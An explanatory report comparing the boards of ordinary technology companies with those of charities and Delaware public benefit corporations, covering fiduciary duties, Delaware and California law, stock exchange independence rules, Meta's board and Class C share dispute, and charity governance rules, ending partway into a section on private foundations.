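# Boards of mission-driven and charity-controlled companies compared with ordinary technology company boards

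## What a board of directors does and whom it serves

A board of directors is the group of people with final authority over a corporation. They rarely run it day to day, but they choose and can dismiss the chief executive who does. They also approve the largest transactions and monitor the risks the business takes. Anyone who can appoint, remove or sue directors therefore has considerable influence over whose interests the company serves.

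In most large technology companies, those powers belong to the stockholders. A few companies are set up differently to hold themselves to a public purpose. A charity controls OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and appoints its directors. At Anthropic, a rival AI developer, trustees with no financial stake elect most of the board. Veeva, a software company, rewrote its charter to name a public benefit. A charitable trust controls the chocolate maker Hershey, and a foundation controls the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk. For the American companies, the differences begin with a few legal rules, many of them in the law of Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate.

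### The board's work and its two duties

Under section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, in the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, the board of every corporation manages its business and affairs or directs others who do. The main examples in *The Delaware Way*, the state's guide for the public, are setting and overseeing long-term plans and hiring and firing executive officers. Some major transactions also need the stockholders' consent. Directors decide as a body, normally by a majority of those present at a meeting, so one director on a board of nine who is worried about a product can argue, vote and resign but cannot stop it alone.

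Each director owes fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act with care and with loyalty to the organisation and its purpose. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves of the material facts and read critically what management gives them, but it does not require them to be right. A Delaware court will usually find a breach of this duty only in gross negligence, a drastic departure from what a careful director would do. Even then, a company's charter (its founding document, formally the certificate of incorporation) may shield directors from paying damages.

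The duty of loyalty governs whose interests directors serve. A director may not use the position for private gain, for instance by steering a contract on unfair terms to a business she owns. Directors also may not have the company break the law to increase profit. They must make a good-faith effort to set up compliance policies and check that senior managers follow them. A company's charter cannot exempt directors from paying damages for breaching this duty.

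When somebody sues, Delaware courts start from a presumption called the business judgment rule. If most of the directors had no conflicting interest, and they acted carefully and in good faith, the court will not second-guess the decision, even if it turned out badly. If most of them had a conflict, they may have to prove that the deal was entirely fair.

### Three legal forms

These duties take their content from the kind of organisation the director serves. An ordinary business corporation has stockholders. A nonprofit charitable corporation has no owners and cannot pay out its surplus as profit. A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit that directors must balance against stockholders' financial interests. (California calls its charities "nonprofit public benefit corporations". Despite the name, they are charities and have nothing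 to do with the Delaware PBC.)

| | Ordinary corporation | Nonprofit charitable corporation | Delaware PBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who elects directors | Stockholders | Members, if it has any; otherwise usually the sitting directors | Stockholders |
| Who can remove them | Holders of a majority of the voting shares, usually without needing a reason | Members; in a California charity without members, a majority of the directors; a court, for serious misconduct | As in an ordinary corporation |
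| Whose interests they must serve | Stockholders', over the long term | The charitable purpose and the people it benefits | A balance of stockholders, people the company affects and the named benefit |
| Who can sue them | Stockholders, or the company itself | The attorney general; in California also the charity, its members, officers and directors, and some others | Stockholders, who need a minimum holding to sue over the balance |

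Anthropic, explaining why it wanted something other than the first column, pointed out that only stockholders can elect, remove and sue directors, and that directors are often paid in shares as well. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook (2026) restated in *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P* that directors have a legal duty to seek to maximise the company's value for its stockholders over the long term, and may look after workers, customers or the public only as a means to that end. A common limit on stockholders' power of removal is the staggered board, in which only some directors' terms end each year. Stockholders of a company with such a board need cause to remove a director early unless the charter provides otherwise. Stock exchanges also set rules on how many directors of a listed company must be independent.

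Nobody in a charity has quite the same position as a stockholder. Some charities have members, who elect the directors much as stockholders would, but Delaware and California both allow a charity to have none. The board is then usually self-perpetuating, meaning that its directors choose their own successors. Under section 5222 of the California Corporations Code, a majority of such a board can also remove a director without giving a reason, but if an outside body named that director, the board needs that body's consent.

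One person can come to control a charity. For eleven years, Fred Kirby II was the only member of his family's foundation, a Delaware charity. He then secretly made his wife and four children members, and in 1986 they voted his three siblings off the board. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court let the removal stand. Justice Walsh wrote for the court that Kirby owed loyalty to the foundation, not to his fellow directors, and that nobody had shown that the foundation suffered. But he also held that those who control a charity have a "special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets", and that an act that plainly threatens those goals is outside the corporation's powers.

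According to Walsh, a charity's beneficiaries are in roughly the same position as a company's stockholders, except that the state attorney general has to represent the beneficiaries. California lets more people sue. In *Turner v. Victoria*, Chief Justice Guerrero (2023) held that a director who sues her colleagues for misusing a charity's assets can continue the case after they decline to re-elect her, since otherwise the accused directors could end a lawsuit by voting out the person who brought it.

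Occasionally a charity has no one in charge. The Stephen A. Marks Foundation had a single director and no members, so when he died in 2022, no one could elect a successor. His widow signed about $80,000 in donations anyway, then asked a Delaware court to backdate her own election to cover the donations. Magistrate Wright (2026) recommended refusing her request in *In the Matter of The Stephen A. Marks Foundation, Inc*, but noted that a court could still appoint her from now on.

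### The Delaware statute on public benefit corporations

Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013. The rules fill eight short sections of the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*. The first section applies ordinary corporation law wherever the others do not change it, so stockholders elect and remove a PBC's directors as they would in an ordinary corporation.

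Section 362 requires the charter to identify at least one specific public benefit. This can be any positive effect, or reduction of a harmful one, on someone or something other than the stockholders as stockholders. The effect may be artistic, medical, scientific or of almost any other kind. Anthropic's public benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good.

Section 365(a) requires directors to run the company in a way that balances the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit. It does not weight or rank the three.

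Section 365(b) then limits challenges to how directors balance these interests. It gives the people affected no rights against the directors. It also protects directors through a safe harbour, under which a director satisfies the duty to the company and its stockholders if the decision was informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Under section 365(c), owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director without a conflict who fails to balance the interests has not, for that reason alone, acted disloyally or in bad faith, so the usual charter protection against damages still applies.

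Section 366 requires the company to send stockholders a statement, at least every two years, of how it has promoted the benefit and the interests of those it affects. The statement must cover the objectives the board has chosen, the standards it has chosen for measuring progress, the facts gathered under those standards, and an assessment of the results. The company need not publish the statement or have an outsider certify its performance unless its charter or bylaws require it.

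Section 367 limits who can sue over the balance. Plaintiffs must own, alone or together, at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company they need only the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth, so $2 million of shares is enough once a listed PBC is worth more than $100 million. Unlisted companies have no dollar alternative, so plaintiffs in one worth $100 billion would need $2 billion of shares.

No Delaware court had ruled on these duties until July 2026, when Cook decided the *Drakes Landing* case. MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, ran short of cash in January 2025. Two funds that had already lent it money and held about a quarter of its stock offered a rescue that would raise their stake to about 85%. They would convert their loans to stock at $2.25 a share, compared with $15.50 in a 2021 funding round. Three disinterested directors formed a committee, hired their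 own lawyers and financial adviser, and looked for other offers. They then approved the deal without the stockholder vote that holders of more than half the shares had asked for, and other stockholders sued.

When an ordinary company sells control, its directors must seek the best price reasonably available, a duty called *Revlon* after the 1986 case that established it. Cook held that a PBC's directors cannot aim only for the best price, because the statute requires them to balance stockholders' financial interests with other interests. He did not decide whether courts should still look harder than usual at how such directors conduct a sale. He dismissed the suit because the plaintiffs had not alleged enough to take the committee's decision out of the safe harbour.

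The safe harbour is broad. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco explain in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that the court read the "no person of ordinary, sound judgment" test as ruling out only corporate waste, which roughly means giving the company's assets away for nothing. The plaintiffs were investors whose complaint was about their money, and they did not challenge the committee's balance as a whole. The safe harbour would also protect a board against a stockholder who thought it had neglected its public benefit.

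Anthropic says the PBC form gives its board "legal latitude" to weigh the public interest. That is a fair description in practice, although the law requires directors to balance the public interest with other interests. Only stockholders can enforce this duty, and almost any informed decision by unconflicted directors will satisfy it.

### What the charter can add

The PBC statute does not regulate who sits on the board. It does not require independent directors, an expert in the named benefit or a representative of the people the company affects. A company that wants such directors must write its own requirement, which section 141 gives it broad freedom to do.

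The charter or bylaws may set qualifications for directors. The charter may also give one class of stock the right to elect one or more directors, and only that class can then remove those directors without cause. It may also give some directors more votes than others. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes how Anthropic's outside lawyers used a special class of stock to give the company's trustees power over the board.

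Under Section 141(a), the board manages the company "except as may be otherwise provided" in the corporation law or the charter. If the charter gives one of the board's powers to someone else, that person exercises it to the extent the charter provides and takes on the duties that go with it. For example, a charter could let an outside panel decide whether to release a dangerous product.

A company can also bargain away some of its board's power by contract. Section 122(18) of the Delaware Code allows such agreements with stockholders despite section 141(a), provided that the terms do not contradict the company's charter and would be lawful if they were in it. The two funds that rescued MPower obtained a governance agreement along with their debt deal. One fund could appoint four directors and the other three, which together made up most of the board. MPower also needed both funds' written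 consent to issue stock, borrow more, or hire and fire managers. The agreement did not change the directors' statutory balancing duty.

### A risky launch under each form

Suppose a company can launch a product now or spend six more months testing it. Launching now brings in an extra $50 million of profit but carries a small chance of an accident that the testing would prevent. The expected harm, which accounts for how unlikely the accident is, is $80 million. Of that, $10 million would fall on the company, through lawsuits and lost customers, and $70 million on other people.

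A director of an ordinary corporation counts the $10 million in full, but counts the $70 million only to the extent that it might hurt the company, for example through new regulation or a damaged reputation. On these figures, stockholders gain $40 million from launching, so the director's duty favors a launch. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a 2024 suit over the management of Meta, the Delaware courts held that directors owe their duties with respect to the one firm they serve. It therefore makes no difference that an investor with shares in hundreds of companies might bear part of the $70 million through the others. But the director may not launch unlawfully, however large the profit, and the business judgment rule would protect her if she waited because she honestly believed an accident would cost the company more than forecast.

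A charity's director starts from the charity's purpose, and the $50 million matters only as money the charity could spend on that purpose. If the charity exists to protect the public from accidents of this sort, the launch works against its purpose and might exceed its powers under Walsh's test. If it exists to treat a disease and the product is the treatment, a six-month delay also works against its purpose, and the director must weigh the patients who would wait against the people an accident might injure.

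The PBC director must consider the $40 million gain for stockholders, the $70 million of harm to others, and the launch's effect on the named benefit. (OpenAI's PBC is an exception on safety questions, where its directors must consider only the mission.) Leaving the benefit aside, the harm exceeds the gain, which favours waiting. But the statute does not require directors to choose the option with the higher total, and a board that studied the risk and had no conflict would very probably be safe in court whether it launched or waited. People injured in the accident could still sue the company for their injuries, but they could not sue the directors for striking the balance badly. Only the stockholders, who expected to gain $40 million from the launch, could do that.

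## The ordinary technology company board

The stockholders who elect an ordinary technology company's board change as the company grows. Founders own nearly all the stock at first, venture capital funds then buy large stakes, and the public may buy shares later.

### How a start-up fills its board

A venture capital fund buys shares in young private companies, hoping that a few will grow enough to pay for the many that fail. It usually buys preferred stock, whose holders get their money back before the founders and employees are paid if someone buys the company. It also asks for a seat on the board. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes this as a way to reduce the risk of the investment.

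Founders and investors divide the seats by contract, often using templates from the National Venture Capital Association, an American trade body. The charter typically lets holders of preferred stock elect a set number of directors. In a separate voting agreement, founders and investors promise to vote for each other's nominees. The association's template provides seats for directors named by investors, directors named by founders, the chief executive, and outsiders acceptable to the others. The number of seats each party gets therefore depends on what it negotiated, and may not match its share of the stock.

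Suppose two founders own all of a company's stock and are its only directors. A first fund agrees that the company is worth $15 million and invests $5 million, which buys a quarter of the enlarged company and one board seat. Later, a second fund agrees on a value of $60 million and invests $20 million, which again buys a quarter. The parties now agree on five seats. The founders fill one, the chief executive (who is also a founder) takes another, each fund fills one, and the fifth goes to an outsider acceptable to both sides. Leaving aside shares for employees, the figures are:

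| | Founders' stock | First fund's stock | Second fund's stock | Founders' seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100% | None | None | 2 of 2 |
| After the first round | 75% | 25% | None | 2 of 3 |
| After the second round | 56.25% | 18.75% | 25% | 2 of 5 |

The founders lose their majority on the board when the second round closes, although they still own more than half of the stock. The voting agreement they signed prevents them from using that stock to vote out the funds' directors. The funds have no majority either, so the outside director has the deciding vote when the two sides disagree. If the outside director joins the funds in dismissing the chief executive, the replacement takes the chief executive's board seat and the founders have only one vote in five.

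Ewens and Malenko found that this sequence is typical in *Board Dynamics over the Startup Life Cycle* (2020), a study of thousands of start-ups. Founders usually control the board at first, outsiders often hold the deciding vote in the middle years, and investors tend to take control later.

Fan and Nguyen take three examples from Delaware lawsuits. At FairX, a futures exchange, two co-founders sat on the board with one director from Hyde Park Venture Partners, which owned about 15% of the company. Hyde Park's director opposed a sale to the cryptocurrency company Coinbase for almost $280 million, but the founders outvoted him. At nCino, which makes software for banks, Insight Partners invested $29 million in 2015 and received the right to name one director. It kept investing, and by 2018 it owned more than half the shares.

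Early investors can lose their influence too. New Enterprise Associates had invested $36.1 million in Fugue, a cloud security company, and Core Capital had invested $1.7 million. Each could name one of the five directors. When Fugue struggled, its board approved a rescue financing that raised only $8 million. The deal converted the old preferred stock into common stock and cut New Enterprise's stake from 32% to 14%. The new investors received 60% of the votes and control of the board, which later sold the company.

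Agreements of this kind normally end when a company lists its shares on a stock exchange. After that, founders who want to keep control usually need a class of shares with extra votes.

### What the stock exchanges require

Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), where most large American technology companies list, both require independent directors. Their main rules are similar:

| | Nasdaq | NYSE | Does a controlled company have to comply? |
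|---|---|---|---|
| Whole board | Majority independent | Majority independent | No |
| Audit committee | At least three members, all independent | At least three members, all independent | Yes |
| Pay committee | At least two members, all independent | All independent | No |
| Choosing nominees | An independent committee, or a vote of the independent directors | An independent committee | No |

In a controlled company, a single person, group or company holds more than half of the votes for directors. The exemption does not apply to the audit committee, which checks the accounts and oversees the outside auditor.

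The board decides which directors are independent, within limits set by the exchange. On both Nasdaq and the NYSE, a director is generally not independent if the company employed her in the past three years, or paid her more than $120,000 in a year for anything other than board service. The exchanges set different limits on payments between the company and another company where the director is an executive. Nasdaq's limit is 5% of the recipient's revenue or $200,000, whichever is more. The NYSE's limit is 2% of the other company's revenue or $1 million, whichever is more.

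The difference can decide a case. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, paid the chip company Broadcom about $2.3 billion in 2025, while Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sat on Meta's board. That was between 3% and 4% of Broadcom's revenue of roughly $64 billion. Meta lists on Nasdaq, and its board judged Tan independent. On the NYSE he would have failed the test. (He left the board in May 2026.)

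Neither exchange disqualifies a director merely for owning stock, even a large amount. Their tests mainly cover ties to the company and its managers, so they are little help in predicting whether a director would give up profit for a public purpose.

Independent directors hold most board seats at large companies. Recent editions of the *U.S. Board Index*, published annually by the recruitment firm Spencer Stuart, report that S&P 500 boards average about eleven directors, of whom roughly 85% are independent.

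### Who sits on Meta's board

Meta has twelve directors. According to its proxy statement, *Schedule 14A Information* (2026), all are independent under Nasdaq's rules except Mark Zuckerberg, the company's founder, chairman and chief executive. As a controlled company, Meta could have had fewer independent directors, but it chose to keep a majority.

Five of the eleven run other companies: Patrick Collison (the payments company Stripe), Drew Houston (Dropbox), Tony Xu (the delivery company DoorDash), John Elkann (the investment company Exor) and Dana White (the Ultimate Fighting Championship). Marc Andreessen and Charles Songhurst are technology investors. John Arnold made his career in energy trading and now co-chairs a philanthropy. Peggy Alford is eBay's chief financial officer and once held the same post at the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, Zuckerberg's philanthropy. Nancy Killefer spent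 most of her career at the consulting firm McKinsey and also worked at the US Treasury. Robert Kimmitt, the lead independent director, is a lawyer and a former ambassador and deputy Treasury secretary.

Nobody on the list built a career in scientific research, child welfare or consumer protection. Meta justifies its choices mainly by the directors' experience in company leadership, technology, finance, regulation and board service elsewhere. When Collison and the banker Dina Powell McCormick joined in 2025, Zuckerberg praised their "experience supporting businesses and entrepreneurs" (Meta, 2025). Powell McCormick left the board that December and became Meta's president the next month.

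Eight of the eleven had some business link to Meta that the board had to consider before calling them independent. Most of these links were minor, such as a director's employer buying advertising on the usual terms. Others were closer. Meta pays Stripe, Dropbox and the Ultimate Fighting Championship for services or sponsorship, and in 2025 it bought a start-up in which Andreessen's firm had a stake.

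Outside directors get most of their pay in stock. The basic rates are $50,000 a year in cash and $375,000 in restricted stock units, which turn into shares if the director stays until a set date. A new director also gets units worth $1 million, spread over about four years. Houston, who sat on one committee, received $80,000 in cash and $421,272 in stock in 2025, so stock made up 84% of his pay. Andreessen, a director since 2008, held 261,784 shares in April 2026, worth about $173 million at the price on the last day of 2025.

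The board discusses harm to the public as a business risk or a legal duty. Its audit and privacy committee oversees the accounts as well as young users' well-being, generative AI and privacy.

### What Zuckerberg's votes leave the others able to do

Meta's Class A shares carry one vote each, and its Class B shares, nearly all of which Zuckerberg controls, carry ten. In April 2026, he owned about 13% of the company but had 60.8% of the votes. He can elect every director and, because the board is not staggered, remove any of them at will. If Class B falls below half of the votes, directors will serve staggered three-year terms under Meta's charter, and only they will be able to fill vacancies. Other stockholders would then have more votes than Zuckerberg, but they would need at least two annual meetings to replace most of the board.

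The results in Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) show how much Zuckerberg's votes matter. At the May 2026 annual meeting, a proposal about ending the two-class structure lost by 3.65 billion votes to 1.31 billion. Zuckerberg's shares carry about 3.42 billion votes. If he cast them all against the proposal, about 85% of the other votes were in favour. Elkann was elected at the same meeting, but if Zuckerberg voted for him, more than half of the other votes on his election were withheld.

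Meta does not publish vote results by share class, so outsiders have to calculate these figures themselves. The Illinois State Treasurer (2026) urged stockholders to support a proposal for Meta to do so. That proposal also lost, though by the same calculation it received nearly two thirds of the other votes.

However, outside investors would not necessarily have steered Meta towards a public mission. Another proposal asked for a report on linking executives' pay to improvements in child safety, and only about 11% of the votes other than Zuckerberg's were in favour.

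Directors whom a founder can remove at will can still bargain with him, as three Meta directors did in 2026. Meta needed money for AI, but selling more Class A shares would dilute Zuckerberg's votes. He could also owe billions of dollars if California passed a wealth tax that was due for a vote that November. *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (Gerut, 2026) describes months of sometimes contentious talks between him and a committee of Kimmitt, Songhurst and Xu about a new class of non-voting shares, Class C, that Meta could issue and Zuckerberg could sell without reducing his control.

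Zuckerberg first asked for 20 Class C shares for every existing share, plus a pay package. The committee called this "excessive", according to *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan* (Dina, 2026). Its members discussed resigning at one point, but eventually agreed to one Class C share for every existing share, with more to follow only if Meta's stock price reached very high targets. Zuckerberg could sell a fifth of his new shares at once, and the rest only if he gave up an equal number of his high-vote shares.

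The committee had some leverage because under Delaware law a board must propose most charter changes before stockholders can approve them, and an independent committee's approval makes a deal easier to defend in court. But the directors were negotiating with the man who could replace them, and the final terms kept his control intact. Gerut points out that Meta could have raised about $700 billion by selling ordinary shares before he lost his majority, so the company had other ways to raise money.

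Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026), the notice it sent to stockholders, reports that Zuckerberg's entities, which held 56.1% of the votes, approved the plan in writing. The law required no other stockholder approval, and Meta held no meeting where others could vote.

### Delaware's 2025 law on independence

A week after the plan became public, two union benefit funds and two individual investors sued Zuckerberg and the rest of the board in Delaware. As Dina reports, the plaintiffs allege that Zuckerberg "bullied" the committee and that its three members were not independent of him. The plaintiffs point out that Xu gave at least $2 million to a political committee fighting the wealth tax. Xu had told the board that he and Zuckerberg were friends, but said this would not affect his judgment.

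Delaware's Senate Bill 21 (SB 21), which became law in March 2025, made claims like this harder to win. Before that, judges looked at all of a director's ties to the person whose deal was in question, including friendships. In *Sandys v. Pincus* (2016), for example, the Delaware Supreme Court doubted that a director of the games company Zynga was independent of its founder, because she and her husband owned a private plane with him.

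SB 21 rewrote section 144 of Delaware's corporation law. If a listed company's board has found that a director meets the exchange's independence test, courts must now presume that she is disinterested in any deal to which she is not a party. When the deal involves a controlling stockholder, the board must also have applied the exchange's test to her ties with that stockholder. To overcome the presumption, a plaintiff needs "substantial and particularized facts" showing that the director has a material interest in the deal or a material relationship with someone who does. Being nominated or elected by the controlling stockholder is not enough by itself.

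The law also made it easier to protect a controlling stockholder's deal from challenge. In a 2024 case about the dating company Match, the Delaware Supreme Court had held that the business judgment rule protects such a deal only if an independent committee approves it and the other stockholders approve it by majority vote. Under SB 21 either approval is enough, except for a deal that takes the company private, which still needs both. Meta did not ask its other stockholders to vote, so its protection under SB 21 depends on the committee's approval unless it can show that the Class C plan was fair.

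The Delaware Supreme Court upheld SB 21 in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy* (2026), rejecting arguments that the legislature had unconstitutionally taken power from the state's business court, the Court of Chancery. That court can still stop founders from entrenching themselves. It blocked a stock restructuring meant to preserve the founders' control of Cloudflare, an internet services company, and Law360's *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court* reports that Cloudflare may seek an immediate review. *Meta setzt die Ausgabe der C-Aktien während der Klagen aus* (Dobler, 2026) reports that Meta will not issue its Class C shares while lawsuits continue and that the trial is due in April 2027.

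### Features of a traditional technology board

A traditional technology company's board has four characteristic features, but a board can have some of them without the others. For instance, a charity that controls a company could appoint directors who are technology executives but own none of the company's stock.

- Most directors have founded, run, financed or advised businesses, often in technology.
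- Outside directors receive much of their pay in the company's stock, or already own a significant amount of it.
- Founders or investors choose the directors, through contracts at a start-up and through their votes at a listed company.
- The board recruits mainly for experience in building large businesses, finance, regulation and corporate governance, and seldom for expertise in the harm its products might do.

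## The board of a public charity

A public charity has no stock to pay its directors with and no investors to choose them. It may still recruit much the same people as a technology company, because the law sets few limits on who can sit on a charity's board.

### How charities fill their seats

When a seat opens on a self-perpetuating board, the sitting directors look for a candidate, often among people they know. *Available Briefs*, a research guide from BoardSource, an American organisation that advises charity boards, describes a "continued reliance on personal and professional networks". A board that recruits this way can keep a charity's purpose steady for decades, but nobody can vote the directors out if they lose interest in that purpose.

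Members of a charity, such as supporters who pay annual dues to a conservation society, can vote out its board. This protects the charity's purpose only if enough members care about it and vote.

According to the State Bar of California, a California charity may also let a party that is neither a director nor a member choose directors and veto changes to the charity's articles of incorporation (its charter) or bylaws. A founder could give these powers to a university, for example, to make the charity's purpose harder to change.

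The bylaws may also reserve a seat for whoever holds a particular post, such as the dean of a local medical school. Under the California Legislature's *AB 1233* (2009), such a person has the same vote and obligations as any other director. A dean voting on the charity's business must therefore put the charity's purpose ahead of the medical school's interests.

### Who serves and what they are paid

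BoardSource has surveyed charity boards since 1994 under the title *Leading with Intent*, or LWI. Most of the charities that answer are small. The latest survey covered 468 public charities in the summer of 2026. Of these, 40% had an annual income below $1 million and only 16% had more than $10 million, according to BoardSource's *Overview of LWI Participants* (2026). Any chief executive or board chair could take part, and BoardSource warns in *Survey collection* (2026) that the results may not hold for American charities in general.

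Charity boards averaged about fifteen members in surveys before 2023, compared with about eleven at S&P 500 companies. BoardSource's *Overview of LWI Participants* reports that the median board chair in the 2023 survey of 543 charities had served on the board for six years. Of the chairs, 53% were women and 77% were white.

Many directors of prominent charities are executives or donors. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Does Board Leadership Look Like America* describes an analysis of 150 people in Omaha, Nebraska, who each sat on at least three nonprofit boards. Nearly two thirds were chief executives, presidents or executive directors. People who sit on several boards are probably more likely to be executives than other directors, so the share across all charity boards may well be lower.

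Rae (2026) argues in *Nonprofit Boards Are Failing the Sector. Here's How to Fix Them* that well-known charities put wealth and influence ahead of expertise or a connection to the mission when they choose directors. She recalls a women's fund with a budget of $1.5 million and two dozen directors. Preparing for their quarterly meetings occupied the whole staff, yet when a crisis came, the directors worried about their reputations and avoided decisions. Rae's opinion draws on sixteen years of working with charities and serving on their boards, but she has not measured how common such failures are.

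Charities also struggle to represent the people they serve. The Urban Institute's *Nonprofit Leadership Is Out of Step with America's Changing Demographics* describes a survey in which 16% of the nonprofits that mainly served people of color had all-white boards. Nonprofit Law Blog's *2026 Leading with Intent Survey* (2026) summarises BoardSource's earlier findings that most charities recruit directors from current or former participants in their programmes, but that their boards still lack strong links with the communities they serve. One or two former clients on a board of fifteen may not be enough to create those links.

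Charity boards differ most clearly from technology company boards in how they pay directors. Most American nonprofits rely on volunteer directors, according to BoardSource's *Board Member Compensation*, although the law allows reasonable pay, which can help people without savings to serve. The Council on Foundations' *Board Compensation* reports that foundations pay more often, but that fewer than a quarter pay any of their trustees. Meta's outside directors receive large stock awards, but a volunteer director gains nothing personally when a charity's income rises, unless she owns shares in a company that the charity controls.

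Much of what people expect of a charity board is custom:

| | What the law requires | What charities usually do |
|---|---|---|
| Size | One director is enough in California and Delaware | About fifteen directors on average |
| Terms | In a California charity without members, at most six years at a time, with no limit on reappointment | Many set a limit; among foundations, three terms of three years is the most common |
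| Pay | Any pay must be reasonable | Most directors serve unpaid |
| Independence | California limits the share of paid insiders and their relatives; Delaware sets no minimum number of independent directors | Most directors are outside volunteers |
| Community representation | No general requirement | Many charities recruit people who have used their services, but links with the community are often weak |

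In a June 2026 survey by C3 Nonprofit Consulting Group, 75% of the 63 private and community foundations surveyed had term limits.

### California's limit on paid insiders

Section 5227 of the California Corporations Code allows "not more than 49 percent" of a charity's directors to be "interested persons", which means no more than four on a board of nine.

An interested person is anyone the charity has paid for services in the past twelve months, whether as an employee, as a contractor or in another role. Reasonable pay for serving as a director does not count. The definition also covers the paid person's close relatives, including parents, children, siblings, spouses and several kinds of in-law. If the board exceeds the limit, anyone with the right to sue over a breach of the charity's trust may ask a court to correct it. The court can add or remove directors.

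The rule prevents a charity's staff and their families from forming a majority of its board, but it does not cover many other conflicts of interest. Giving money to the charity, in any amount, does not make a director an interested person, and neither does friendship with the chief executive. The definition covers only payments by the charity itself, so a director could own $100 million of stock in a company that the charity controls without becoming an interested person.

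Section 5227 does not apply to a charity incorporated in Delaware, even if all its offices are in California. Section 5003 of the California Corporations Code applies the state's nonprofit law mainly to corporations organised under that law, and the law of the state of incorporation generally governs a corporation's internal affairs. Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024) conclude in *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* that legal questions about the composition of OpenAI's nonprofit board "belong to Delaware alone". Delaware has no separate nonprofit corporation act, and its general corporation law contains no equivalent of section 5227's 49% limit.

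### What the tax agency asks about governance

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, asks most larger charities about their boards every year in Part VI of Form 990. A charity must state how many voting directors it has and how many are independent. It must disclose family and business relationships among its directors, officers and key employees, and any significant diversion of its assets. It must also say whether members or outsiders can appoint directors or must approve the board's decisions.

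For Form 990, a director is not independent if the charity or a related organisation employs her. She also fails the test if they paid her more than $10,000 in the year as a contractor, or if she or a relative had certain reportable dealings with them. Related organisations include companies in which the charity holds a majority of the stock, so this test covers some conflicts that section 5227 does not. But a major donor can still count as independent, and owning stock in a related company does not by itself disqualify a director.

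In Part VI, the charity also reports whether it has written policies on conflicts of interest, whistleblowers and keeping documents, and how it sets its chief executive's pay. According to the form, the tax code does not require these policies. The code also does not require a minimum number of independent directors, so a charity can report that it has no independent directors without automatically losing its tax exemption.

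The answers matter because other people read them. An article on the IRS website for charities describes the form as the most readily available source of data for donors, state regulators, journalists and researchers.

According to Aprill and colleagues, however, the IRS checks that a charity pursues some valid exempt purpose, not that it keeps the same one. A charity that changes its purpose can report the change on Form 990. A board that dropped medical research in favour of art education might keep the charity's tax exemption, even if the change violated the charter.

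### When a representative board counts in a charity's favour

Federal tax law treats every charity as a private foundation unless it fits one of several exceptions. Churches, schools and hospitals qualify as public charities because of what they do. Many other charities qualify by showing that their money comes from a broad range of sources.

Under the main public support test, at least a third of a charity's support over five years must come from the public or government. Gifts from any one donor count as public support only up to 2% of the charity's total support. This cap does not apply to grants from government or most other publicly supported charities. A separate test covers charities, such as theatres, that earn much of their income from fees.

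Suppose a charity receives $10 million over five years. Its founder gives $7 million, a government agency gives $1 million, and thousands of small donors give $2 million between them. The founder's money counts only up to 2% of the total, or $200,000. Public support is therefore $3.2 million, or 32% of the total, and the charity narrowly fails the one-third test.

The charity can still qualify under a variant that requires only 10% public support, but it must show that it is organised to attract new public or government money continually. The IRS also considers other facts, including whether the public uses the charity's services and whether its board represents the public's broad interests or the private interests of a few donors.

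Under the Treasury's regulations, the people who make a board representative include public officials or people they choose, experts in the charity's field, and community leaders such as educators and clergy. In a membership charity, directors elected by a broad membership also count. The founder in the example would therefore have a reason to appoint doctors or teachers instead of relatives and business partners.

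This incentive is weak because a representative board is one factor among several, and a charity that reaches the one-third threshold does not have to show that its board is representative.

### Who can take a charity's directors to court

A state attorney general can investigate a charity, sue to recover misused assets and ask a court to remove directors. A California charity must usually give the attorney general at least 20 days' written notice before it disposes of all or substantially all of its assets. The California Attorney General's regulations define what counts as such a transaction and how to give notice.

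California also prohibits transactions between a charity and a director who has a material financial interest in them, unless they meet one of several exceptions in section 5233, according to Nonprofit Law Blog's *California Nonprofit Law*. The attorney general or a court may approve the deal. Otherwise, the directors without an interest in it must generally find that it is fair and benefits the charity, and that the charity could not get better terms with reasonable effort. If no exception applies, a court may make the interested director pay damages.

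In California, section 5142 lets a charity, its members, officers and directors, and anyone with a contractual or property interest in its assets sue over a breach of charitable trust. The attorney general may also authorise a private person, called a relator, to sue. The section does not mention ordinary donors or the people the charity serves.

Delaware's rules are narrower. Aprill and colleagues note that its statute lets only members of a charity sue on the charity's behalf. If the charity's documents do not mention members, the law treats those who elect the directors as members, which on a self-perpetuating board means the sitting directors. A director who loses her seat may therefore also lose her right to sue, although Aprill and colleagues think such a claim might be possible. In California, the *Turner* decision allows directors to continue a suit they began before losing their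 seats.

For most Delaware charities, enforcement therefore depends on the attorney general. Aprill and colleagues describe the state as "remarkably hands-off" with nonprofits and say that regulators' depleted budgets make it hard to act against a large organisation. Few private parties have a financial reason to sue, because a charity has no stockholders, who in a company may see their shares rise in value if they win a case on its behalf.

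An attorney general's authority over a charity may not extend fully to a company beneath it. Before OpenAI restructured, Dorff and Whitmer (2025) warned in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose* that the attorneys general could end up supervising a nonprofit that lacked the power to carry out their decisions. What an attorney general can achieve therefore depends partly on which powers the charity has kept over the company.

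### The stricter rules for private foundations

A private foundation usually gets its money from one person, family or company. In 1969, Congress imposed special rules on such foundations, partly because it worried that wealthy families were using them to keep control of businesses while giving little to charity.

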